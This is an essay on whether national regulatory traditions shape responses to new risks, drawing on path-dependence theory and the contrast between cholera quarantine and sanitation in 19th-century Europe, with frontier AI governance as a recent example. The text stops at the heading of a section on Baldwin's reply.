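# How National Regulatory Traditions Shape Responses to New Technological Risks

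## The claim and how it can be tested

When cholera reached Europe in the nineteenth century, Prussia and Britain responded differently to the same disease. Prussia sealed its borders, isolated travellers and shut away the sick, much as states had long done against plague. Britain eventually let people and goods move freely and concentrated on cleaning up the filth that most observers there thought caused it.

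A common explanation for contrasts like this one is that each country has a regulatory tradition, a lasting way of controlling risks that includes its usual laws, agencies and procedures and its assumptions about what the state may ask of citizens. On this view, officials who face an unfamiliar danger do what they already know how to do. Howlett and Tosun, in *National policy styles*, date the idea to the mid-1970s, by which time many academics had noticed that a country's policymakers settle into a distinctive style, which affects what they decide.

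The explanation is still in use. *Bathtubs, Boundaries, and Sandboxes* (2026), a paper on the European Union's AI Act, assumes without testing that approaches to AI diverge because legal traditions do, and says the EU has a "historically anticipatory and top-down regulatory tradition". It also describes the AI Act as part of a gradual move toward bottom-up governance, so the label "top-down" must fit fairly loosely.

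### A weak form and a strong form

The claim that tradition shapes a country's response to a new risk has a weak form and a strong form. The weak form is that existing bodies act first because they already have staff, money and legal powers when the risk appears, whereas a legislature would have to create a new agency. The strong form is that a country's tradition explains which regulatory instrument it picks and why it picks differently from other countries.

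*Patterns of Policy Instrument Choice* (Howlett and Ramesh, 1993) defines policy instruments as the fairly small number of means by which governments carry out their policies. These include bans, licences, taxes, inspections and public enterprises, as well as soft law, meaning guidance, codes and standards that are not legally binding in themselves. Non-binding texts are now a large part of how states approach AI. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) found that only 22 percent of the provisions it mapped were in binding law.

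Howlett and Ramesh point out that no government has every instrument available to it, because social and political constraints favour some and inhibit others. A state's regulatory repertoire is the set of instruments and institutions it already knows how to use, such as quarantine, licensing, inspection, liability suits or voluntary codes. The strong form of the claim is that states choose from their repertoires, and that the repertoires differ enough to produce different choices.

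States also differ over when to act. Precaution means acting against a possible harm before there is firm proof of it, for instance by banning a substance suspected of being harmful. Calling a whole country "precautionary" is a strong-form claim and needs the same evidence as any other strong-form claim.

The newest risk people apply the claim to is frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. The AI Act defines a general-purpose model, roughly, as one that can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks and that other firms can build into many products. Which models count as frontier models is partly a legal decision. According to Schwab and colleagues, California's Senate Bill 53 of 2025 sets the threshold at models trained using more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations.

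Either the weak or the strong form could be true without the other. Suppose two countries each assign a new risk to the health ministry, and both ministries copy the same foreign licensing scheme. The weak form holds because existing bodies acted first, but the strong form fails because tradition doesn't explain the choice of instrument and the countries' responses don't differ. Or suppose a government sets up a new agency, which issues licences exactly as the country's older agencies do. The weak form fails because no existing body took on the risk, though the strong form might still be right.

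### Why continuity alone proves little

The weak form of the claim is nearly always true, so it is a poor guide to anything else. Rose (1990) argues in *Inheritance Before Choice in Public policy* that politicians entering office have to accept the commitments of past governments as given, because laws, organisations and budgets carry those commitments forward whatever the newcomers prefer. He tested how long policies last using spending data for hundreds of British programmes over the forty years after the Second World War. Page (2023), in *Inheritance, choice and change*, quotes Rose's summary that "policy makers are heirs before they are choosers", along with a remark from his earlier work on British statutes that the stock of existing laws affects government far more than the smaller flow of new ones.

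AI fits the pattern, since four in five of the bodies that Schwab and colleagues mapped held mandates older than general-purpose AI. Their twenty jurisdictions include the EU, Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile, which come from more than one regulatory tradition. If governments this different mostly rely on bodies they already had, that reliance can't explain the differences between them.

An existing body acting first is only weak evidence that tradition governed the response. Suppose an existing body would act first in 95 out of 100 cases if tradition governed the response, and in 80 out of 100 if tradition had no influence. Learning that an existing body acted first should then raise an observer's confidence that tradition governed the response from 50 percent to about 54 percent.

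Inherited programmes can also change. Rose concludes that old commitments can produce large changes that nobody foresaw when the commitments were made, which he calls "change without choice". An agency may therefore keep its name and budget line while its work becomes something its founders would not recognise.

### What the strong form needs

The strong form of the claim requires three kinds of evidence: one country handling different risks in similar ways, different countries handling the same risk in different ways, and a documented link between the regulatory tradition and the choice.

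Similar handling of different risks is evidence of a national tradition only if the risks have little in common. If a state treats two infectious diseases alike, the whole reason may be that the diseases are alike. It must also be possible to describe the tradition without referring to the response it is supposed to explain. Otherwise the argument is circular, because it explains a country's quarantines by a tradition of quarantine for which those same quarantines are the only evidence. Baldwin's *Contagion and the State in Europe* finds "national temperament, habit and custom" a plausible but unsatisfying answer because of this sort of vagueness.

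Kagan and Axelrad's *Regulatory Encounters* describes the American style of regulation as adversarial legalism, meaning that policy is made and enforced through lawyers, formal rules and lawsuits. The book reports that, compared with regulation in other rich democracies, American regulation tends to have more detailed rules, more frequent use of formal legal methods, more expensive legal disputes, harsher penalties, more court review of officials' decisions and less predictable outcomes. An observer can check for each of these traits in a new field of law without assuming the answer in advance.

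The same book also describes variation within the United States, which is a reason for caution in calling a regulatory style "national". Some policy areas and communities are relatively free of adversarial legalism, and some state environmental agencies routinely fail to penalise violations. Enforcement offices differ markedly in how strictly they apply the rules. If agencies within one country differ from each other as much as countries do, the explanation probably lies with the agency or the sector rather than a national tradition.

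To hold as much as possible constant when comparing countries, Kagan and Axelrad's contributors followed individual companies. Each of their ten case studies takes one multinational corporation with similar operations in the United States and at least one other economically advanced democracy, under broadly similar legal norms, and compares its dealings with officials and courts in each country. Because the firm and the activity stay the same, the remaining differences mostly come from the regulatory systems. With some exceptions, the American operations faced much higher costs and delays. The editors add, more tentatively, that the American approach often did not protect the public any better.

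This design is good for showing that national styles exist. It shows less about what happens when a risk is new, since many of the cases concern settled matters such as landfill permits, patents and debt collection. A large corporation with a reputation to protect may also be treated differently from a small one.

Asbestos gives a sharper contrast, which Kagan and Axelrad take from earlier research. In the 1970s and 1980s, Dutch workers suffered asbestos-related disease at five to ten times the American rate. Dutch law allowed them to sue their employers, but they brought fewer than ten such cases between 1981 and 1991, relying instead on a publicly funded compensation programme. American claimants bypassed the workers' compensation system and had filed an estimated 200,000 claims by 1992. Both countries had courts and a compensation scheme, so the available instruments can't explain the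 gap. It looks like an effect of tradition, although a difference in how much the schemes paid could produce similar figures.

The best evidence of a link is a record of somebody choosing an instrument because it, or the office that would run it, already existed. *Between Niti and Nyaya* (2026), a study of AI policy in American states, comes fairly close. It notes that an inventory fits an existing office and reporting routine, while a complaint process with real authority needs new staff and legal standing. One legislator expected most of the everyday regulatory decisions on AI to fall to "the agencies that already regulate those spaces". This at least provides a mechanism, since the familiar option is easier to adopt. Theories of path dependence start from the same point and hold that earlier choices make some later ones easier or more likely.

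But the study also found states reusing each other's tools, such as inventories, which appear in both Oklahoma and Texas. A state may have an inventory because its own offices could easily run one, or because another state had one first. The inventory looks the same either way, so only the record of the decision can show which explanation is right.

### The rival explanations

Copying is one of five explanations that compete with tradition, and each of them predicts something that a researcher can look for.

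A country that an epidemic reaches early has to act before anyone knows what works, while countries reached later can watch and adjust. Baldwin argues that this position, which he calls geoepidemiology, shaped how European states responded to contagion more than the type of political regime did. According to a review of the book, *Peter Baldwin, Contagion and the State in Europe, 1830–1930*, he thinks that it ultimately shaped the dominant political culture as well. If so, the tradition that is supposed to explain a country's response to epidemics is partly a product of them. The argument should carry over to machines and chemicals, since a country that adopts a technology early will usually have the early accidents too. It predicts that countries with different traditions but similar exposure will respond alike.

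Quarantine is expensive for anyone who moves goods. Commercial interests typically resisted it, according to the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology's *Comparing Pandemics (Part Two)*, and in Britain and the Netherlands those interests were gaining political power. The apparent liberal tradition in these countries might therefore reflect merchants' preferences. To test this, researchers could find a country whose industries changed while its legal habits did not, and check whether its policy changed too.

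**The nature of the hazard.** In *National Styles and Policy Sectors*, Freeman describes scholars who argue that the character of an issue produces the politics around it, rather than the reverse. Freeman contrasts this with the view that policymakers in each nation develop durable methods of their own. Kagan and Axelrad name some features that matter for enforcement, including how easily inspectors can see a violation, how serious the harm would be and how well firms can bear the cost. This explanation predicts nearly the opposite of the strong form of the claim. Countries should respond similarly to the same risk, and each country's response should vary from one risk to the next.

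From the early 1980s governments almost everywhere began to privatise. Howlett and Ramesh treat this as a problem for every theory of instrument choice that looks only within one nation, because countries with very different institutions and politics moved in the same direction at roughly the same time. No single national style can explain that. They argue that governments learn from their past, from other sectors and from each other, and suggest that Britain's sale of British Telecom and America's deregulation of domestic air travel encouraged other countries to adopt similar measures. They draw on the concept of "lesson-drawing" from Rose, who also stressed how much governments inherit. Copying usually shows in borrowed wording and the order of dates. Some rules are also alike because treaties and EU law require countries to harmonise them.

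**A recent disaster.** Kagan and Axelrad's list of influences on enforcement includes a recent, well-publicised catastrophe that people can blame on weak regulation. A strict response may come from the last scandal and have little to do with old habits. This is probably the hardest rival explanation to separate from tradition, since the laws and agencies that a disaster leaves behind become part of the tradition within a generation. It helps to check whether the habit existed before the disaster.

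Several of these causes can operate at once. Wurzel, in *Environmental policy-making in Britain, Germany and the European Union*, attributes British and German differences over air and water pollution to a combination of ecological vulnerability, economic cost and capacity, political salience, and regulatory style. Tradition is then one of four causes, and the disagreement is about how much weight to give it.

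### Two questions to ask of every case

One way to test the claim is to check whether a state acted through an existing body or a new one, and whether the instrument it used was familiar or new. A body counts as existing if it had staff, a budget and legal powers before the risk appeared, even if it has since changed its name. An instrument counts as familiar if the same state had already used it on another risk. An instrument that a state takes from abroad for the first time counts as new, because otherwise copying another country would be mistaken for following a national tradition.

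Take a city where electric rental scooters appear on the streets one spring.

| | Familiar instrument | New instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **Existing body** | The traffic police fine people who ride on the pavement, as they already fine cyclists. | The traffic police make rental firms program their scooters to slow down near schools. |
| **New body** | A new scooter office issues permits to rental firms, on the model of the city's taxi licences. | A new scooter office makes rental firms program their scooters to slow down near schools. |

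The police fines fit both forms of the claim, but they are weak evidence for the strong one, since scooters and bicycles pose similar hazards and that similarity could explain the fines. The permits are more informative. The city created a new office, which still chose to require a licence, so the habit evidently doesn't depend on any one agency. When the police impose software limits, the weak form holds but the strong form is in doubt, and when a new office imposes them, both forms are in doubt.

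Even the permits don't settle the strong form of the claim, because it is also about why the city across the border responded differently, and the table covers only one city. If the other city has no history of taxi licences and left its scooters to the courts, tradition becomes a serious candidate explanation. If it issued the same permits in the same month, one city may have copied the other, and that should be checked.

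## How past choices constrain later ones

If a national tradition shapes the response to a new risk, past decisions must still have influence when the risk appears. Theories of path dependence try to explain what makes that influence last.

Pierson (2000), in *Increasing Returns, Path Dependence, and the Study of Politics*, complains that scholars use "path dependence" in two senses without saying which they mean. The broad sense is only that earlier events affect later ones, which is true of almost everything. Pierson prefers a narrower sense based on what economists call increasing returns, in which each step along a path raises the benefit of taking the next step along it. He borrows the political scientist Margaret Levi's image of a tree climber, who can clamber from one branch to another but tends to follow the branch on which she began.

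### The urn

The standard illustration is the Pólya urn. A player starts with one red ball and one blue ball in an urn, draws one without looking, puts it back with another ball of the same colour, and repeats. The first draw is equally likely to be red or blue. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one blue, and the chance of red on the next draw is 2/3. After a second red, it is 3/4.

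In ten draws, every number of reds from 0 to 10 has the same probability, 1/11, unlike the number of heads in ten coin tosses, which is most likely to be around five.

Ten reds in a row is the easiest case to check. Its probability is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 × … × 10/11, which cancels to 1/11. Seven reds and three blues can come in 120 orders. In each order, the denominators run from 2 to 11, the reds contribute the numerators 1 to 7, and the blues contribute the numerators 1 to 3, so every order has probability 1/1,320. Multiplying by 120 gives 1/11 again. In general, *k* reds can come in 10!/(*k*!(10−*k*)!) orders, each with probability *k*!(10−*k*)!/11!, and the product is always 10!/11!, or 1/11.

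Nobody can predict the share of red balls at which a run will settle, but each run does settle. The first draw moves the share from 50 percent to either 67 or 33 percent. After a thousand draws, one more moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. Similarly, two countries that start out alike could acquire different regulatory repertoires because of an accident, such as which ministry had inspectors available when the first factory exploded.

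In *Path Dependence*, Scott Page (2006) compares the Pólya urn with one in which the player adds a ball of the opposite colour to the one she drew. If 60 percent of the balls are red, she will probably draw a red and add a blue, which pushes the urn back toward an even split. After ten draws, the results are very different from the Pólya urn's.

| Reds in ten draws | Pólya urn | Fair coin | Opposite-colour urn |
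|---|---|---|---|
| Exactly five | 9% | 25% | 39% |
| Four to six | 27% | 66% | 88% |
| All ten | 9% | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in about 40 million |

In the opposite-colour urn, past draws affect the next draw but not the long-run mix of colours. Page thinks scholars often confuse these two kinds of influence. A historian may show that a scandal led a government to tighten its rules and that the complaints that followed led it to relax them. Past events influenced both decisions, but every country could still arrive at much the same rules in the end.

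### Whether increasing returns are necessary

Page also argues that increasing returns are neither necessary nor sufficient for history to have lasting effects. He shows they aren't necessary with an urn of balls in four colours. Drawing a red adds a maroon, drawing a maroon adds a red, and green and brown are linked in the same way. Drawing a colour makes that colour less likely next time, so no colour has increasing returns. But reds and maroons increase each other's share at the expense of greens and browns, and which pair dominates depends on luck in the early draws. Licensing and inspection might support each other in the same way. A licence gives inspectors something to check, and their reports give the licensing office grounds for refusing the next applicant.

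Page uses the early car market to argue that an option can gain advantages as more people adopt it without the outcome depending on the past. Petrol, steam and electric cars all became cheaper and more convenient as more people bought them, and electric cars outsold petrol ones at first. But drivers could carry petrol in a can, and most Americans lived in the countryside, where there was little electricity. Page expects that petrol would win almost every time if history were run again. Similarly, a country may stick with inspection for a century because inspection works best, and a country with a different past would have ended up with it too.

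In his view, path dependence usually arises because one choice makes the alternatives worse. The usual example is the QWERTY keyboard layout, which many economists think survived only because typists had already learned it. Someone who has bought a QWERTY typewriter has little use for a second machine with a different layout. By contrast, typewriters and video recorders both became more useful as they spread, but neither made the other less useful, so the order in which people bought them made no difference. Limits on money, time and attention make choices compete everywhere. For example, an agency that spends its budget on inspectors can't spend the same money on chemists.

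This useful correction changes what a researcher should look for. A researcher should show both that an old instrument got easier to use and that it crowded out some alternative. The correction weakens Pierson's account less than it seems to, though, because politics inherently involves rivalry. For example, a law binds people who voted against it, and only one candidate wins a seat.

Another, stronger point of Page's is that the order of past draws from a Pólya urn does not affect the odds of the next one, so seven reds and three blues give the same odds in whatever order they were drawn. Historians mostly care about order, because a disaster just before a law passes may well change the law, while the same disaster a year later may only lead to an inquiry. The urn is therefore a poor model of a country's history, though it illustrates well how accidents get locked in.

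### Why politics is hard to reverse

Pierson starts from work by the economist Brian Arthur, who identified four conditions under which a technology becomes entrenched: it is expensive to set up, people get better at using it, it is worth more when others use it too, and people choose the option they expect to prevail. All four apply to public bodies. A new agency needs offices, staff and a statute before it does anything useful, and once it exists, firms and other agencies arrange their work around it.

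Pierson adds reasons that are peculiar to politics:

- Most political goals need many people to act together, so each person backs whatever the others seem likely to back.
- Laws apply to everyone, and people who dislike them can't simply take their custom elsewhere.
- Whoever holds authority can use it to change the rules in their own favour, and a small advantage may grow.
- It is hard to tell whether a policy is working. People tend to notice evidence that fits what they already believe, so mistakes can survive for a long time.

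The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis object that a bad path is seldom worth worrying about, because investors who spot a better option can profit by backing it. Pierson replies that this may be true of some products but is hardly true of institutions, since investors cannot buy up a failing ministry. Politicians also look ahead less than investors do, because the burdens of a switch come before the next election and the benefits after it. In 1981 David Stockman, Ronald Reagan's budget director, declined to tackle the long-term finances of the American pension system because he considered them "some other guy's problem". Legislators often make their laws hard to repeal on purpose, because they expect their opponents to be in office one day.

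Some of Pierson's evidence comes from the sociologist Theda Skocpol, who traced every American voluntary association that had ever enrolled more than one percent of the population (half that for single-sex groups). Of the forty founded before 1900, ten were still above the threshold a century or more later. That persistence is impressive, but these were voluntary associations rather than regulators. The evidence also doesn't show why they lasted, and some may have done so because they remained useful.

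A government can sometimes escape a past choice by ordering everybody to change at once. Pierson's own example is Britain's switch to the metric system, which he regards as an easy case because the main difficulty was getting people to switch on the same day.

### Five channels of inheritance

If small drones appeared over the towns of a country that had never seen them, at least five things from the past could influence how its government responded.

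If an aviation authority already has legal powers over anything that counts as an aircraft, it can ban drone flights near airports within days, without waiting for a new law. These powers also shape which part of the problem gets attention. A statute written to stop collisions lets officials deal with drones that endanger planes, but may give them no way to stop drones from filming people's gardens.

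Staff and budgets constrain later choices in a similar way. Rose points out that politicians inherit organisations along with laws, and the authority already pays inspectors who know how to examine airframes and pilots. Teaching them about drones is cheaper than hiring a new inspectorate, although they may keep looking for the faults they were trained to find.

Standard procedures also constrain later choices. Graham Allison, in *Conceptual Models and the Cuban Missile Crisis* (1969), argued that much of what governments do is the output of large organisations following their routines, and that it is often a mistake to treat it as the deliberate choice of a single mind. He noted that Soviet crews in Cuba in 1962 laid out their missile sites in familiar patterns and did not camouflage them, which helped American analysts recognise them. On this view, an organisation's current behaviour is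 the best guide to what it will do next. An aviation authority that routinely processes pilot licences, for example, will probably devise something similar for drones.

Officials may keep to a procedure because it saves money or because they think it proper. In *Showing the path to path dependence*, Sarigil (2014) adds habit as a separate mechanism, which he says theorists of path dependence have neglected. Officials who keep a procedure to save money can be expected to drop it when it becomes expensive, but those acting from habit may not notice the added expense.

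Organised interests are the fourth channel. Flying schools that sell courses for the pilot's licence will want drone pilots to need a licence too, and they already know whom to lobby. This channel is easy to confuse with the rival explanation that commercial interests, not tradition, decide policy. A reasonable rule is to count an interest as part of the inheritance only if earlier regulation created or strengthened it, which includes the flying schools but excludes drone manufacturers.

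The last channel is analogy, in which a new technology is classified by its resemblance to an older one. A drone classified as a small aircraft belongs to the aviation authority, while one classified as a flying camera belongs to the privacy regulator, which has different powers, staff and lobbyists. Pierson's remark that people fit new information into existing "mental maps" suggests that this choice is often made without much debate. Analogy probably matters most in the first weeks, because it determines which body's powers, staff and routines apply. Much of the argument over which older technology AI resembles is about which body should regulate it.

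### Critical junctures

A critical juncture is a short period in which several options are open and the choice made has lasting effects. Pierson insists on separating this idea from path dependence, which explains why the choice lasts. He adds that a small event at the right moment can matter as much as a war.

Wilsford (1994), in *Path Dependency, or Why History Makes It Difficult but Not Impossible*, uses the distinction to explain health reform in Germany, France, Britain and the United States. He imagines a shopkeeper deciding whether to clear the snow from her stretch of pavement. She clears it if her neighbours have cleared theirs, because customers can then walk along the street. Nobody can predict at the start of the storm whether the street will end up clear or buried, but once a pattern forms, it spreads. Then the storm becomes a blizzard and the power fails. If the shopkeeper sells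 firewood, customers will now wade through the drifts to reach her, whether or not her neighbours have cleared their snow.

Wilsford calls lasting rules and organisations "structure" and a brief convergence of circumstances a "conjuncture". Large-scale reform needs a favourable conjuncture, and the structure determines how favourable it must be. He finds that centralised systems such as Britain's can change course more easily, while the fragmented American system needs a rare combination of events. Germany changed course sharply even though its doctors were well organised and, in 1986, earned about twice as much as French or British doctors after adjusting for prices.

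If the same is true of regulation, then some differences between countries come from how easily each can abandon its past policies, whatever they were. A weakness of Wilsford's scheme is that it treats conjunctures as highly unpredictable, so a scholar can credit structure whenever policy stays the same and conjuncture whenever it changes. The scheme is testable only if someone specifies in advance which events would be enough to change policy.

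### Objections about change

Kay (2005), in *A critique of the use of path dependency in policy studies*, sets out several criticisms of path dependence, including that it is a fashionable label for the intuition that history matters, without a convincing account of how people make decisions over time, and that it explains stability but not change. Kay nevertheless concludes that the concept is valid and useful for studying policy, provided that scholars watch for other processes too.

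Pierson had already partly answered the objection about change. He says that change continues but is "bounded", because past commitments rule out some options and make others harder to adopt. A path ends when something disrupts whatever was sustaining it. This is a good answer when the researcher has identified beforehand what would cause the disruption. For example, if flying schools keep the drone licence in place, the licence should become vulnerable when the schools go bankrupt.

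Theories of path dependence have long been applied to pensions. Hering (2003), in *The Politics of Institutional Path-Departure*, examines how Germany, whose welfare state scholars had called "frozen", partly privatised its pensions between 1996 and 2001. He argues that existing theories explain the adjustments of the 1970s to the 1990s well but not departures like this one. Beland and Powell note that there is little agreement on how large a change must be to count as significant. The same reform can therefore be a departure under one standard and not under another.

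*Understanding the Historical Turn in the Policy Sciences* (Howlett and Rayner, 2006) compares path dependence with three other models of how policy develops over time. *Introduction* (Howlett and Goetz, 2014) summarises the comparison and gives the sociologist James Mahoney's strict version of path dependence, in which only early events matter, they happen by chance, and later events follow by inertia. Few policies fit this version. Howlett and his co-authors call the alternative process sequencing. Order still matters in this model, but turning points grow out of what came before, and later steps can reverse earlier ones. *Process Sequencing Policy Dynamics* (2009) argues that process sequencing explains most policy change better than a model of chance events followed by self-reinforcement.

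Part of this disagreement is about terminology. Pierson accepts that a path may matter because it provokes a reaction against itself, but he declines to call that path dependence. The two models still lead to different predictions, because a long run of strict rules makes the next strict rule more likely under one model but may make a revolt more likely under the other.

**Gradual change.** Wolfgang Streeck and Kathleen Thelen, in *Beyond Continuity* (2005), object to the picture of long calm broken by sudden upheaval. Institutions can change a great deal without any upheaval, and the drone licence could go through several kinds of change:

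- Layering adds new rules on top of old ones, for example a rule that drones must carry a radio beacon.
- Conversion turns an old institution to a new purpose, as when the licensing office begins to use its register to trace people who film their neighbours.
- Drift leaves the rules alone while the world moves, so that a licence written for hobbyists comes to cover a sky full of delivery drones.
- Displacement replaces the old arrangement with another one, perhaps compulsory insurance.

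In *Explaining Institutional Change* (2010), Mahoney and Thelen later tried to predict which of these happens, based on whether defenders of the existing rules can block amendments and how much room the rules leave for interpretation. If the defenders are strong, reformers have to add a layer when the rules are precise, and drift is more likely when they are vague. If the defenders are weak, displacement is more likely when the rules are precise, and conversion when they are vague. Mahoney and Thelen thus go further than Pierson's bounded change by explaining what kind of change to expect and why.

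**Dormant alternatives.** Colin Crouch and Henry Farrell, in *Breaking the Path of Institutional Development?* (2004), think many accounts of path dependence are too deterministic. People facing a new situation may be able to revive solutions they used long ago or borrow ones they use in other parts of their lives. The Pólya urn allows for this. After ten reds in a row, one of the twelve balls is still blue, and the chance of drawing blue never falls to zero. In government, the equivalent might be a power that parliament granted eighty years ago and never repealed.

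### What each theory predicts for a new risk

The theories lead to different expectations about the drones.

| Theory | Expected response | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Path dependence through increasing returns | The aviation authority extends its licences to drones, and the scheme gets harder to replace every year. | The government scraps the scheme after ten years at little cost. |
| Structure and conjuncture | Officials adapt the old rules, unless a crisis and favourable politics coincide. | A radical new regime appears in a quiet year. |
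| Process sequencing | The rules correct whatever people disliked about the previous set. | Officials repeat the approach that caused the last row. |
| Gradual change | The old scheme keeps its name while its content or purpose shifts. | The scheme works the same way for decades, or vanishes overnight. |
| Dormant alternatives | Officials revive an instrument that the country had stopped using. | The instrument has no precedent in the country. |

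Several of these theories can be true together. If the authority extends its pilot licences to drones and then adds the rule about beacons, both path dependence and layering fit, and only later events could show whether the scheme is getting harder to replace or slowly turning into something else. Researchers can therefore learn much more about which theory is right by tracking the same rules for twenty or thirty years than by studying the first months of a response, which is one advantage of historical cases over AI.

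Dormant alternatives are the hardest to test because a state with two centuries of public health law will have a precedent for almost any measure. A precedent matters only if officials knew of it and used it. Old precedents also make it harder to sort instruments into familiar and new. A quarantine law that nobody had enforced for eighty years would count as familiar, yet enforcing it could contradict all the training of the country's living health officials.

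## Cholera, smallpox and syphilis in Europe, 1830–1930

Cholera spread from India to Russia in the 1820s and to western Europe about ten years later. It killed quickly, and no European doctor knew what caused it. Baldwin (1999), in *Enter cholera*, describes treatments including steam baths, acupuncture and rectal injections of turpentine. Doctors also bled patients who were so dehydrated that their blood barely flowed.

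When nobody understands a disease, states have no proven remedy they could all adopt, so their responses are a good test of whether they follow their past practices.

### Plague rules for a new disease

European states had no rules for cholera, so they used the ones they had developed over centuries for plague. The main instruments were the cordon, a line of guards that closes off a border or an infected area, and quarantine, which detains travellers, ships and goods long enough for any disease they carry to show itself. Austria had guarded its Ottoman frontier this way since the eighteenth century. In 1831 Prussia posted soldiers along its eastern border, but cholera still reached Berlin by the end of that summer.

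Britain began in much the same way. England's first Quarantine Act, from the reign of Queen Anne, was meant to keep out a plague then raging in the Baltic, according to *Progress in State Medicine*, an 1898 report of lectures by the Port of London's medical officer. In 1831 the Privy Council used a later Quarantine Act to hold ships from infected Baltic ports. King's College London's *Quarantine 1832* describes a handbook from the following year that explains which flags a ship should fly to report trouble on board. Cholera entered Britain despite these measures, just as it had got past the Prussian soldiers.

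The two questions about body and instrument have much the same answers in Austria, Prussia and Britain.

| First response, 1831 | Body | Instrument |
|---|---|---|
| **Austria** | Existing: the army | Familiar: cordon and quarantine |
| **Prussia** | Mostly existing: the army and provincial officials, under a temporary commission | Familiar: cordon, quarantine and isolation |
| **Britain** | Mostly existing: the Privy Council and the customs service, with advice from a temporary board of health | Familiar: quarantine of ships |

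All three states fit the weak form of the claim about tradition, that governments choose familiar instruments. They don't support the strong form, that traditions make countries respond differently, because all three governments used the same instrument. Nobody could have predicted Britain's later enthusiasm for sewers from its response in 1831. Even the choice of a familiar instrument may owe less to habit than to a reasonable guess that cholera, which was also deadly and also came from the east, would behave like plague.

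### Contagion and filth

Quarantinism is the strategy of stopping an epidemic by isolating people and goods that may carry the disease. It rests on the theory that disease spreads by contagion, passing from one person to another by touch, through the air over short distances, or on objects.

Sanitationism is the strategy of cleaning up the places where disease thrives. Its strongest supporters thought that disease arose locally from rotting matter, stagnant water and overcrowding, and from the bad air, or miasma, they gave off. Because a cordon cannot keep out a disease that starts inside it, they wanted drains, clean water and better housing. Baldwin cites the view that quarantine sought to control people, while sanitation targeted property.

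The evidence available in the 1830s could not show whether diseases like typhus and cholera were contagious or caused by unhealthy surroundings. Doctors who treated typhus patients often caught typhus, but the German physician Rudolf Virchow pointed out that this didn't prove contagion, because the same surroundings might have made both ill. Cholera moved along trade routes, as a contagious disease would, but it didn't seem to spread only through personal contact, and some of the cleanest cities suffered badly while dirty ones escaped. Each theory was partly right. Cholera bacteria spread mainly through water contaminated with sewage, so an infected traveller can bring them to a town and bad drains can then carry them through it.

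Most doctors combined the two theories, and either one could justify the same measure. Officials might move a cholera patient out of his home to stop him from infecting his family or to let the foul air in the house disperse. Historians therefore can't infer officials' beliefs from their orders alone.

### How Britain gave up quarantine

By the middle of the nineteenth century, quarantine had repeatedly failed to keep cholera out of Britain, and it was expensive for a country that depended on trade. *Cholera, Quarantine and the English Preventive System, 1850-1895* (Hardy, 1993) describes a series of international conferences, starting in Paris in 1851, at which most European governments still favoured quarantine and Britain opposed any restriction on commerce.

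Gilbert counts four cholera epidemics in Great Britain between 1832 and 1866 in *On Cholera in Nineteenth-Century England*. In 1848 Parliament created a General Board of Health and allowed towns to set up local boards that could build drains and supply water. *Cholera and the Fight* argues that public fear, particularly in the epidemic of 1849, strongly influenced the health reforms of the following decades.

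Distance also gave English officials some warning of cholera. Hardy explains that by the 1850s they had noticed that the disease tended to reach the east coast of England soon after it broke out in Hamburg. A few cases in autumn usually came before a major epidemic the next summer, so officials had the winter to prepare.

England's last cholera epidemic, in 1866, exposed two weaknesses, dirty water and poorly supervised shipping. Parliament created port sanitary authorities to address the second. In 1873 the Local Government Board officially replaced quarantine for cholera with medical inspection, according to *Quarantine*, an earlier report of the same London lectures.

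*The Cholera in New York* describes how arriving ships were inspected. Customs officers boarded each ship and reported any suspected cholera to the port's health officials. The ship then waited while a medical officer examined everyone on board. He sent cholera patients to the port hospital and could hold doubtful cases for up to two days. He let healthy passengers leave after taking their names and destinations, and he warned the health officers of those districts.

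The American editor who printed this account added a note warning that it was a dangerous mistake to quarantine healthy passengers together with the sick. Inspection also had a weakness, because the medical officer would let through people who carried cholera without symptoms. These carriers were a serious problem for quarantine too, since no port could detain every traveller who might be one.

Cholera deaths in England fell sharply. *The Prevention of Cholera*, an article from 1896, gives 53,293 deaths for 1849 and 20,097 for 1854. After the disease returned to Germany in 1892, England had 135 deaths in 1893 and none in 1894. The article attributes the decline to inspection and sanitary precautions. Hardy attributes it partly to cleaner water and partly to luck. Typhoid, which also spreads through water, persisted in parts of the country into the 1890s, so an imported case of cholera could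 still have started an epidemic.

Supporters of sanitation were often more confident than this evidence justified. In a lecture that *Precautions against Cholera* reported in 1885, a Mr Hart claimed that quarantine had never kept cholera out of any European country. He contrasted Rome, which had pure water and had escaped the latest epidemic, with Naples, which lacked pure water and had not escaped. Rome and Naples differed in too many other ways for this comparison to prove much.

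By then the British system combined disinfection, isolation of the sick, surveillance of travellers and compulsory reporting of cases. Baldwin calls this mixture "neoquarantinism", as Wu Qiqiong explains in *近代歐洲傳染病的控制* (吳, 2007), a Chinese-language review of Baldwin's book. The system used ideas about contagion as well as sanitation, so it gave the customs service, which had once enforced quarantine, a new purpose. International conferences at Venice in 1892 and Dresden in 1893 adopted its methods, and Parliament repealed the old Quarantine Act in 1896.

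### Ackerknecht's explanation

The historian of medicine Erwin Ackerknecht gave the best-known explanation of why Britain and its neighbours had diverged. In *Anticontagionism between 1821 and 1867* (1948), he argued that autocratic and conservative regimes preferred quarantine and liberal ones preferred sanitation. Quarantine puts the community before the individual and needs soldiers and officials to enforce it, whereas sanitation does not restrict trade or travel, which suited merchants and manufacturers.

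In his earlier work on small societies, Ackerknecht had found that people accept medical ideas largely because the ideas fit their other beliefs, and he thought something similar had happened in Europe. According to the Max Planck Institute for Social Anthropology's account of his argument, scientists couldn't settle how cholera spread, so people in each country filled the gaps according to their political ideals. A Prussian official and a Manchester cotton merchant could read the same medical reports and sincerely draw different conclusions, without either of them ignoring the science.

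This is a version of the strong claim about tradition, and it fits the middle of the century fairly well. It fits the 1880s badly. When cholera broke out in Egypt in 1883, *The Approach and Prevention of Cholera*, a medical report from that August, listed how long each country was holding travellers:

| Country | Days of quarantine |
|---|---|
| England | 0 |
| Germany | 6 |
| Russia | 6 |
| Italy | 20 |
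| France | 21 |
| Spain | 21 |

Tsarist Russia was much more lenient than republican France, the opposite of what we would expect if autocracy produced quarantine. These figures come from one summer, but Baldwin describes the same reversal over a longer period. Late in the nineteenth century, Germany sided with Britain at international negotiations, and France, which had earlier been fairly relaxed, demanded strict controls in the Middle East.

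### Baldwin's reply

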